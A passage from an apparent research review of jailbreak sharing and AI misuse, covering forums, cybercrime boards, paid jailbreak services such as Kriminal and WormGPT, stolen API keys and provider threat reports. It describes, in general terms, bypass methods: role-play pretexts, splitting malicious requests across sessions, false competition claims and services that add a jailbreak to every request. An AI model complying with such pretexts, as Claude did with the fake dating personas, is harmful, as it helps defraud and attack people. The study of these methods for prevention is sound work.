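Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September on, websites supplied more than 75%, and most of the website jailbreaks in the collection came from FlowGPT, where anyone could post a prompt. Although this looks like spatial displacement, Shen and colleagues attribute it to the appeal of the new websites, where people had begun to package a jailbreak and a model together as a service.

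Piet and colleagues relabelled a version of the same data and found that many of the FlowGPT prompts served a different purpose from DAN. These prompts were long role-playing scenarios, often meant to produce sexually explicit stories, and nobody could reuse them for other requests. Some of the apparent move may therefore have been a new group of users arriving. Neither study reports how many forum contributors went on to post on websites.

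*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. These figures can't show whether people had returned to Discord and Reddit, because the study monitored neither FlowGPT nor r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

### Whether novices need the forums

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreaks from many of the same places, leaving out those that forum users had voted down, and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Only four qualified as universal jailbreaks, which meant, among other things, that they avoided a refusal more than half the time on average across all three models and every kind of prohibited request. A novice who picked a jailbreak at random from a forum would probably have found that it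 worked poorly, which helps explain why sites had voting.

They then asked 92 people to write jailbreaks of their own. Half rated themselves as novices and half as more expert, though all had used ChatGPT before. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story and could make as many attempts as they liked. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples.

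Most novices (39 of 46) entered the prohibited request unchanged, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Small changes by 21 of them, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, also failed. Some novices never succeeded. Others invented pretexts that worked, including one type not found among the 448 collected jailbreaks. Everyone who tried that type got at least one detailed fake story.

The experts tended to do better, and they also borrowed far more. 41 of the 46 experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often reusing the same phrases and character names. (The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89%.) Their advantage may have come partly from knowing what other people had posted.

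Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their jailbreaks, which made no reliable difference. But when Yu and colleagues built a system that used a model to repeatedly rewrite 766 of the failed prompts, 729 eventually worked. Software like this could make novices less dependent on forums. The study used a single, fairly mild task on a model that was easy to jailbreak by later standards, so it can't show that novices would succeed with something harder.

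### What a shared supply means for prevention

When many people copy the same jailbreak, a provider that blocks it raises the effort for all of them. Blocking the jailbreak makes more sense than pursuing its author, because many contributors post once and never return.

Jailbreaks also seem to have changed slowly enough for a provider to keep up. Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on jailbreaks from early 2023. It missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later, but retraining it every week on its own judgements almost eliminated the increase. Much of this test relied on simulated use. The researchers guessed how often people used each jailbreak from votes on JailbreakChat, assuming that novices chose popular ones and experienced users chose whatever was gaining votes. The test largely left out jailbreaks that people kept to themselves.

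Some jailbreak writers tried to keep their prompts private. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users explicitly asking others not to post these jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. Closing a public forum may make it harder for casual users to get a working jailbreak, but the provider may also take longer to learn about new ones.

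### People who want adult fiction

Sexual fiction makes up a large part of what people have shared. Piet and colleagues sorted 2,674 prompts and set aside 1,036 (39%) as single-purpose role-play, all of it from FlowGPT. These prompts could be useless for anything else. When Shen and colleagues combined one FlowGPT jailbreak with a request for political campaign emails, ChatGPT stayed in character and declined, replying that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". It answered the same request in detail without the jailbreak.

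Conversation logs contain similar material, and the one jailbreak that *WildChat* prints in full is for interactive sexual fiction. The logs can't show how common this is among ChatGPT users in general. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that *WildChat* offered free access without an account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. Other people want violence in their fiction, like the person in Grosse and Ebert's survey who needed a gory scene for a book.

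These users may find it fairly easy to switch, since a story can be enjoyable even if a weaker model wrote it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about intimate role-play on the companion chatbot service Character.AI, has a category for posts about why people joined the service or left for another. The category includes migration tools that community members built. People can leave for many reasons besides refusals, so not all of these posts are evidence of displacement, but they show users helping one another to move.

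### People who share altered models

Other people publish open-weight models with the refusals already removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measured this on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The researchers searched for telltale terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories (project pages) they found.

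GPT-5 classed 12,360 of these as connected with removing safeguards, including 3,471 original uncensored models. The other 8,889 were compressed copies, merged models and datasets. Compressed copies can run on cheaper computers and can stay online after someone deletes the original, so taking down one uncensored model may achieve little unless the site also finds its copies. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. These applications make uncensored models easier to use for people who lack the skill to set one up.

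These are counts of repositories, not of people or distinct models. They don't show how many people download the models, or whether those people want them for erotica, security research or help with a crime.

### Reddit's ban and its unknown effects

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in 2023. Members also discussed jailbreaks for Gemini, Claude and Copilot, according to the security company Pillar Security. Reddit banned the subreddit on 18 December 2025, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the same day. Reddit cited Rule 8 in its notice, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site, and apparently gave members no warning.

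At about the same time, X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms to prohibit jailbreaking intended to override safety controls. The change took effect on 15 January 2026, and users who broke the terms could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also mentions, without details, that GitHub was removing repositories, but it reports no closures by Discord.

The article describes Discord servers filling up with displaced Reddit users, and others moving their jailbreaks to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. It gives no numbers, and it appeared within hours of the ban, too soon to tell whether people stayed.

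Nobody seems to have published data on what the subreddit's members did after the ban, although researchers have tracked the users of other banned subreddits. A study could measure how many former members joined a Discord server, how many of those posted there, and whether people who only read the subreddit joined too. Pliny's Discord server was an obvious destination, so comparing its membership before and after the ban would be a useful start. If the few regular contributors moved and most readers did not, people would still be inventing jailbreaks, but fewer casual users would come across them.

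### Which motives posts can reveal

Some prompts make their purpose fairly clear. A long erotic scenario is probably the work of someone who wants erotica. Most universal jailbreaks, however, are templates with a blank where the user adds a request, and the blank could hold a joke or a plan for fraud. The relabelled data from 2023 show how often this leaves the purpose unknown:

| Type of prompt | Number | What it shows about purpose |
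|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose role-play from FlowGPT | 1,036 | Often a wish for explicit fiction |
| Universal jailbreak without a request | 866 | Almost nothing |
| Universal jailbreak with a request | 72 | One thing that somebody asked for |
| Everything else, including harmless prompts and requests without a jailbreak | 700 | Varies |

Of the 938 universal jailbreaks, 92% contained no request, so most don't show what the user wanted. The technique is also weak evidence of this, because people can use one technique to cause different harms, or different techniques to cause the same harm (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*). Even someone who requests a drug recipe may only be testing the jailbreak.

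The discussion around a prompt can reveal more than the prompt itself. People who compare results, ask for votes or improve one another's work get some social reward from it, whatever else they want. But the comments come only from people who chose to post. Many people in Grosse and Ebert's survey wanted information, and someone who has just got an answer has little reason to post about it.

Public posts over-represent people who want an audience, including hobbyists seeking recognition and campaigners who want to embarrass AI companies. Someone planning a crime has good reason not to leave a public record. Someone selling a jailbreak also loses by publishing it, because customers could then get it for free and the model's provider could block it.

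## Jailbreaking on cybercrime forums

Some offenders need other people, so they leave a public record on cybercrime forums, where they buy tools, swap methods, find partners and complain about products that don't work. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas follow what people on these forums wrote about AI from the launch of ChatGPT to July 2026, a period long enough to show how offenders responded as jailbreaking became harder.

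### The CrimeBB archive

CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, collected over more than 15 years. Some of the forums are on the ordinary web, and others are on the dark web, which can be reached only with anonymity software such as Tor. Anyone can join the forums, which cover topics including hacking, stolen accounts, video game cheating, romance scams and spam websites.

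Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. After dropping threads that began before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, running up to 10 December 2025. This total is not a count of discussions about AI, because a single match was enough to include a thread.

The researchers then sorted the threads into 122 topics using a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. They identified 11 of these topics as AI-related, including one about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The AI-related topics never had more than 100 threads a month. But on six boards devoted to AI, the model failed to assign 44% of the threads to any topic, so its counts are a better guide to trends than to totals.

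Most of the findings come from reading forum discussions. Two researchers closely read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", describing a program in plain words and letting an AI system write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

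The language model selected 81% of the closely read threads. Hughes and colleagues warn that this selection alone would have been misleading, because it missed more common uses of AI that appeared in the other samples.

The researchers later extended the archive search to 10 July 2026, which added 77,395 threads and brought the total to 175,290. The added threads covered seven months, at about four times the earlier monthly rate. The increase is consistent with a surge of interest in AI, although changes in what the archive collected could also have contributed. The researchers read 575 threads for this update, and the language model had selected all but 27 of them, so the findings for 2026 are less certain than the earlier ones.

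### Excitement about "Dark AI"

Hughes and colleagues use "Dark AI" for products advertised as language models without safeguards. Sellers promoted these products on most of the major forums and often claimed that the models had been retrained on criminal material. Other members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted chats in which a model discussed crime, usually in very general terms.

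The researchers found little sign that anyone was using the products. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Many reviewers said the products were not very useful and that the code didn't work unless the user already knew how to fix it.

People who said they had developed one much-publicised product eventually described it, in a 2024 post, as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT or by using the freely available model they had built the product on. The researchers reworded the post slightly to protect the writer.

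Even on forums devoted to crime, much of the interest in jailbreaking seems to have come from curiosity and recreation. Hughes and colleagues compare it to other things newcomers do to feel like hackers, such as installing specialist software or paying for trivial criminal services. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, so a chatbot was a poor substitute for a forum.

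Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and members talked more about doing their own jailbreaks of mainstream models. But Dark AI products did not disappear. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reported a new one that September.

### Jailbreaks become scarce and short-lived

From late 2024, forum members grew increasingly frustrated with jailbreaking. They said methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. The most popular jailbreaks of 2023 had circulated for months. Many members also reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than American ones.

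Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, looked more closely at part of this period, using a security company's search tools to find 163 relevant threads on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Unlike CrimeBB, their sample included elite forums that vet new members or admit them only by invitation.

Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the recorded themes. Forum members compared how easily different models could be jailbroken, and described DeepSeek as compliant and Claude as resistant. One member offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Others shared academic papers about new methods and discussed whether criminals could use them. Ready-made jailbreaks were still circulating, including some for DeepSeek and Meta's open-weight Llama models, so working jailbreaks were probably scarcest for the best-protected models.

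Neither team tested the jailbreaks. The estimate of "a week or a few days" comes from forum members, and people tend to complain when a method fails rather than when it keeps working. Still, these members wanted jailbreaks and had no obvious reason to make the AI companies look good.

### The move to offline models

Some of the discussion then turned to well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models run offline. Hughes and colleagues describe these models as "frozen in time". A developer can't patch a copy that has already been downloaded, so old jailbreaks keep working on it.

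Despite this reliability, users found the offline models slower and much less capable. The models also needed powerful hardware and did not update. One member of an elite forum begged others to stop recommending them, claiming that a home computer would never provide even 1% of the speed and power of a commercial service. On Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, someone asked how long it would take to train a malware-writing model on a single high-end graphics card. Others replied that it could take months or years and that the result would never be perfect.

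Offline models offered more privacy. According to Dupont and colleagues, experienced users agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police. One advised removing even folder names from questions and treating every new chat like a summons to an investigator's office. Members were also wary of criminal AI services, which might be police traps or contain hidden code to steal from customers.

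This is useful evidence that risk matters to people with criminal aims, as situational crime prevention would predict. But the fear of being watched gave them a reason to use an offline model or disguise their requests, and did not necessarily make them stop. This fear was also a minor theme, accounting for 3.2% of the themes recorded.

Nobody has counted how many people moved to offline models. The researchers saw forum discussions change, which could mean that the same people switched or that different people started posting more. Someone who gave up on jailbreaking would probably not have posted about it.

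### Ordinary use of Claude in 2026

In January 2026, many people on the forums began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing at the same time. They used it much less for anything specific to cybercrime than for the general programming that an illegal business needs, and safeguards can do little about such ordinary requests.

Claude was most useful to people who could already program. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and members complained more about code that had become hard to maintain. It also became common for people to announce that they had finished an AI-assisted project and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Before 2026, skilled members had described similar benefits from using chatbots to look up errors and write routine code, which did not require a jailbreak.

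Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods grew more elaborate. One method from spring 2026 involved several pieces of software and more than one company's model. Hughes and colleagues take the added complexity as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful. Members also sold accounts and asked for help evading bans, and scammers increasingly offered other members access to Claude that the scammers themselves did not have.

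### Which of these changes were displacement

A change counts as displacement only if a preventive measure caused it. Some of the changes on the forums could easily have happened without safeguards.

| Change | Form of displacement | Did offenders keep the benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| From Dark AI products to jailbreaking mainstream models | A change of method, but disappointment with the products probably caused it | Yes, and the results may have been better |
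| From American chatbots to DeepSeek | Target | Partly: fewer refusals, but many users considered the American models more capable |
| From hosted models to offline ones | Target, with old jailbreaks as the method | Partly: more privacy and jailbreaks that lasted, but weaker and slower output |
| From a banned account to a new or resold one | Method | Yes, at extra cost and until the next ban |
| From jailbreaking to ordinary use of Claude | Method, for anyone who switched because of refusals | Yes for routine code, no for content that Claude refuses |
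| From seeking AI access to selling fake access | Offence, if the same people did both | Unknown |

The move to offline models is the clearest case, because forum members linked it to the difficulty of jailbreaking hosted models. It also fits Cornish and Clarke's reasoning about alternatives. Offline models did not offer similar benefits for similar effort, which would explain why people kept looking for Claude jailbreaks and complaining that they were hard to find.

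The spread of Claude is much weaker evidence of displacement. Forum members took it up when everyone else did, and most would probably have done so whatever happened to jailbreaks. Members mainly used AI for spam websites, cheap e-books, romance scams and other schemes that often earn little. These schemes were well established before ChatGPT existed, so their prevalence doesn't show that safeguards pushed hackers into fraud.

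Beginners who can't get malware from a chatbot can also use an older alternative, the ready-made hacking scripts that circulate on the forums. Sellers often give these scripts away once they become less effective. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users generally got more out of the scripts than out of AI coding tools. A chatbot's refusal may therefore not prevent the crime.

### Why sceptical researchers credit the safeguards

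Hughes and colleagues criticise the AI industry, arguing that frightening predictions about AI help companies attract investment and favourable regulation. They also argue that much of the writing on AI and cybercrime relies on security firms with something to sell. They admit that praise for AI companies' safeguards may seem counter-intuitive in a paper critical of the industry, but call the evidence "compelling".

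The researchers' argument is mainly economic. Most of the crime on these forums brings in little money per victim or per website, so it is profitable only when someone can repeat it cheaply at scale. A jailbreak that lasts three days can help one person with one task, but it is a poor basis for a product or an automated process because somebody has to keep finding replacements. Safeguards can therefore limit the scale of misuse even if people can get round each one. The researchers accept that safeguards will not deter motivated attackers.

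In 2023, one forum member offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues reason that such services would have few customers if anyone could easily make the pictures, and suggest tracking the prices to measure how well safeguards work. They contrast these services with Grok, the chatbot on X, whose image generator let untrained users make sexualised images of real people in early 2026.

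Tracking prices is a promising idea, but one seller's price list can't show a trend. Customers may also have paid to avoid installing software. Dupont and colleagues can't provide the missing data because they excluded threads about sexual images, most of which came from forums with less skilled members.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press statement about the CrimeBB study, goes further and credits safeguards with "significant effects in reducing harm". The forum posts show that prohibited answers became harder to get, but not that fewer people became victims of crime.

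A lack of skill could also explain much of beginners' poor results. They achieved little even with dark AI products, which were supposed to have no safeguards. If refusals had been the main obstacle, these products should have been more successful. But at least one of them ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model much weaker than the leading chatbots, so its failure is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with an unrestricted version of the best model available. Safeguards may have kept beginners from using the only models good enough to make up for their lack of skill.

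### Where AI comes up in discussions of fraud

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. They then searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

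| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including false refund claims | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Using the data and documents against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
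| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.3% of the total) mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The monthly rate of mentions was about 20 times higher after ChatGPT's release than before it, but the first mention in the execution stage did not come until May 2024, and the first in the extraction stage not until February 2025.

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI discussion is concentrated in the first three stages. By the paper's counts, those stages contain 97% of the AI mentions (its text gives 86%), but they also contain 91% of all posted content. As a share of content, AI came up about as often in discussions of forged documents as of fraud techniques, though the hacking community was an exception to this pattern.

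Jailbreaking seems to have been a minor topic among these fraudsters, even within this discussion. The category that included jailbreaks had 77 matches, some of which were about other subjects such as identity checks, while the names of crime-branded models had 109. The keyword search will have missed people who used other words.

The division of labour matters for prevention. About 72% of the 50,761 accounts posted in only one stage, and the three later stages shared fewer users with one another than chance would predict. A safeguard that stops someone from writing malware therefore directly affects one kind of specialist, and affects the others only if they can't get the malware elsewhere. A money launderer could also benefit from a tool that someone else built with AI and have no reason to mention it.

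### What forum posts can miss

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may not post about what works, but argue that major gains from AI would have produced a market in tools and tutorials, as earlier innovations did. They found no such market for AI-driven hacking. The argument is fairly strong for open forums, where people have reason to post what works because it can attract customers or admiration.

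Forum evidence is weaker for the most capable offenders. Dupont and colleagues note that members may withhold valuable knowledge to protect an advantage or avoid the police, and that some posters are undercover security analysts posing as criminals. Both papers mention Anthropic's report on state-sponsored hackers who used its AI for espionage, and such groups have little reason to discuss their work on a forum. Ordinary offenders may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube.

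A fall in discussion can be a sign of success. Posts about writing web articles automatically peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to people having worked out how to do it. They interpret the decline in Dark AI discussion as disappointment. The number of posts fell in both cases, so the distinction rests on what people wrote. Some reported success with articles, but hardly anyone did with Dark AI.

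The findings about offline models may already be out of date, because most of the complaints about quality are from 2025. In December 2026, *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that experts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University judged that open-weight models now achieve results comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. If so, an offender who moves offline gives up much less quality than before.

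Hardware may also be becoming less of an obstacle. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over models left exposed online. The attackers used the hijacked models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, while the owners paid the running costs. Someone who can do this gets a model without buying a powerful computer or opening an account that a provider could ban.

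The finding that beginners gain little from AI could also become less true as models improve. The finding depends on models making mistakes that only a skilled user can spot and correct. Beginners were still complaining about such mistakes in the first half of 2026, but a more reliable model would need less correction, and refusals would then matter more.

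## Paid services and misuse found by investigators and providers

Sellers of jailbroken models have to advertise, so investigators can find them, buy from them and sometimes read their code. People who use a mainstream model for fraud or spying leave a record with the company that runs it. Both kinds of evidence cover offenders who would never answer a survey, but only those whom investigators or providers have noticed.

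### How a jailbreak service makes money

A jailbreak service finds jailbreaks for its customers and replaces them when they stop working. The simplest version is a website that adds a jailbreak to a customer's question, sends both to a mainstream model and returns the answer. Customers don't need an account with the model's provider, so they don't risk losing one.

Sellers reach the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's, and normally pay for each request. They can avoid paying by using a stolen API key, the code the provider uses to identify whom to charge. Sellers also need a web host, a way to take payments (often in cryptocurrency) and somewhere to advertise, and any of these suppliers can cut them off.

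Other sellers run an altered open-weight model on computers they own or rent. They pay for hardware rather than for each request, and no model provider can cut them off. Few sellers seem to have trained a model from scratch. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that most products on the criminal market in early 2026 were jailbreaks, repackaged commercial services or altered open-weight models.

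### The market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. It examined 212 products from 2023, but only 14 were commercial services. The other 198 were custom chatbots that anyone could use on the chatbot-sharing sites Poe and FlowGPT. The products the researchers could trace ran on eight models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two uncensored open-weight models.

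The researchers found the public chatbots by searching for terms from criminal advertisements and filtering the results with software that detects "not safe for work" text. They counted a chatbot as malicious if it produced usable malware, a phishing email or a fake website at least once in three attempts. Someone might have made such a chatbot for another purpose, such as explicit role-play, so the 198 are not a count of people with criminal aims.

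The commercial market was small. The researchers found 25 advertisements for these services among 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. Eleven sellers placed the advertisements, and one of them placed 11 of the 25.

The researchers obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples, and asked each for malware, phishing emails and fake websites. The results for malware show how little the price revealed about quality:

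| Service | Price | Model behind it | Share of malware requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% |

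The services wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two known weaknesses in real call-centre software. Only 22 compiled, and none worked. Their phishing emails also did poorly. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues note that even the most expensive service, at $199 a month, cost half as much as a $399 computer worm. But the worm was a finished program, while subscribers got code they might have to repair.

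The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum users reported similar experiences with WormGPT. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. This is good evidence that selling such a product could make money, whether or not the seller delivered it. But the number of payments suggests that the most famous product on the market had at most 84 customers.

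WormGPT's operators announced its closure and blamed media pressure, but other sellers kept using the name. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a site that claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for an unrestricted model, a figure the security company doubts.

Only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained were still available by March 2024. Two had lost their websites, and the other three stopped working when OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. The retirement applied to everyone, but it affected these sellers much as a ban would have. Of the 25 advertisements for the services, 24 were still online.

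### Kriminal and its suppliers

Kriminal sells "uncensored" AI from an ordinary website that appears in Google's search results. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, shows that the service is a jailbreak of somebody else's model, although its operators denied this on a cybercrime network. ThreatDown's investigators read the code that Kriminal's website sends to each visitor's browser. It contained a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit.

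Kriminal mainly used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It reached models from Mistral and Meta through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models. Customers could also choose Claude, but the code didn't show how Kriminal got access to it. When the investigators asked Kriminal what it was, it named Grok and revealed the jailbreak it added to requests. ThreatDown treats these answers as suggestive only, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like.

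The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a similar Grok-based product that someone had already offered on the criminal site BreachForums in February 2025.

Kriminal had a free tier and four subscriptions, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Customers could instead pay 10 cents a message for Grok or 15 cents for Claude. A dossier on a person cost 55 to 90 cents. The most expensive subscription included specialised assistants for tasks such as writing exploits and building false identities.

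Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* points out that nobody has verified these numbers. If they are roughly right, the average user had sent about eight messages, and at 10 cents each, all the messages together would have brought in only $1,840. Subscriptions could have brought in more, since subscribers also pay for messages they never send. But many of the "active users" had probably just tried the free tier.

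ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. A payment company, for example, sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what the customer bought. This argument is weaker for xAI, which receives the prompts. Kriminal added the same block of text to every request, so xAI could search for that text and close the accounts that sent it. Kriminal could then reword the text, open new accounts or rely more on its other models, but each would take time and might make the product worse.

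Grok's terms of use prohibit jailbreaking it and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). As of 19 August, when ThreatDown published its findings, Grok's developer had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts.

### Luciferus and Trim

An advertisement on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026 promoted Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos concluded, with low confidence, that it ran on a version of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a product should appeal to the forum members who complained that jailbreaks stopped working within days.

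Markovic reports that the forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while Luciferus's own website charged $22 to $47.14. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, which is malware for controlling someone else's computer. Luciferus supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test did not show whether it worked.

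Before entering the business, a Russian-speaking user called Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language cybercrime forum in March 2026, openly describing it as a way to earn trust. On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the guide to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 31 March.

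The product combined jailbroken Claude with GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, and 14 conventional scanning tools, so part of its value did not come from the jailbreak. Both writers call it commercial, but neither reports a sale. Trim claimed to depend on jailbreaking for income, gave the first 50 testers free access, and was looking for partners to help make money from the product. Trim therefore probably wanted profit but had to build a reputation first, because strangers on a criminal forum have little reason to trust a new seller.

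Trim's posts also show roughly what it costs to switch models. Trim bought a Claude API key from an unauthorised reseller for $4. When Claude refused, Trim recommended several other models, including one that was free to use online. As a last resort, Trim suggested renting a powerful server for $3 an hour to run an uncensored model, or about $2,160 a month if it ran constantly. A person with an occasional request could easily afford the hourly rate, but someone running a service for many customers would need steady sales to cover the monthly bill.

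### Stolen access and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of sellers and developers in a federal court in Virginia. They belonged to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, and had used API keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online to get into AI services, including OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. They then resold the access, along with instructions for making prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

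A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others published the lawyers' personal details. The speculation and blame suggest that losing their anonymity frightened members, as the risk mechanism would predict. Publishing the lawyers' details looks more like the defiance that Wortley expected from heavy-handed prevention.

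In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the seizure had disrupted the network, but published no figures on how many users gave up and how many found another supplier.

Other criminals have continued to steal keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking political activist who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An ordinary ban works poorly against stolen keys because the account belongs to an innocent customer, who has to notice the theft and replace the key.

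Some sellers also defraud people who want cheap access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it said was discounted Claude access but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole its customers' Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

### Misuse with and without a jailbreak

Many of the people in the providers' reports got what they wanted by making ordinary requests. Anthropic banned a Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to write to suppliers and draft tender documents, apparently to get around European trade controls. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in a covert influence campaign who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports and format data for spreadsheets.

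Ordinary requests can also cause serious harm. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversations going. The studio's instructions looked like those of a normal role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled.

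Some people did get refusals. One Iranian malware developer made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The developer had more success after splitting the work into small web-development tasks across separate sessions. Splitting work this way counts as jailbreaking if the aim is to hide a prohibited purpose. No single message looks like a jailbreak, though, so a provider has to connect the sessions to notice it.

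Lying to a model can also be enough to get its help. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini model had refused to help a hacker with links to China, then helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who instead used a jailbroken Gemini to write political posts, steal passwords and run a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at Americans.

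A refusal may stop one part of a plan without stopping the rest. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

Few of these people seem to have wanted harm for its own sake. The scammers wanted money, and the officials and contractors were trying to watch or discredit somebody's opponents, so profit and harm are difficult to separate as motives. People's reasons also affect how they respond to extra effort. A freelance scammer may drop an idea that takes too long, while an official whose job is surveillance may keep going because he has a salary and a manager who expects results.

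### After a ban or a refusal

The Anthropic report is unusually informative about what people did when a safeguard or a ban got in their way:

| Person or organisation | What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an AI platform for virologists | Banned the accounts it had linked to the platform | The operator returned within days, then used new identities and sent biology prompts to more permissive models |
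| Researcher working on bird flu | Used classifiers to block the work on stronger models | The researcher used two weaker Claude models |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Put stronger cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable model | Staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model |
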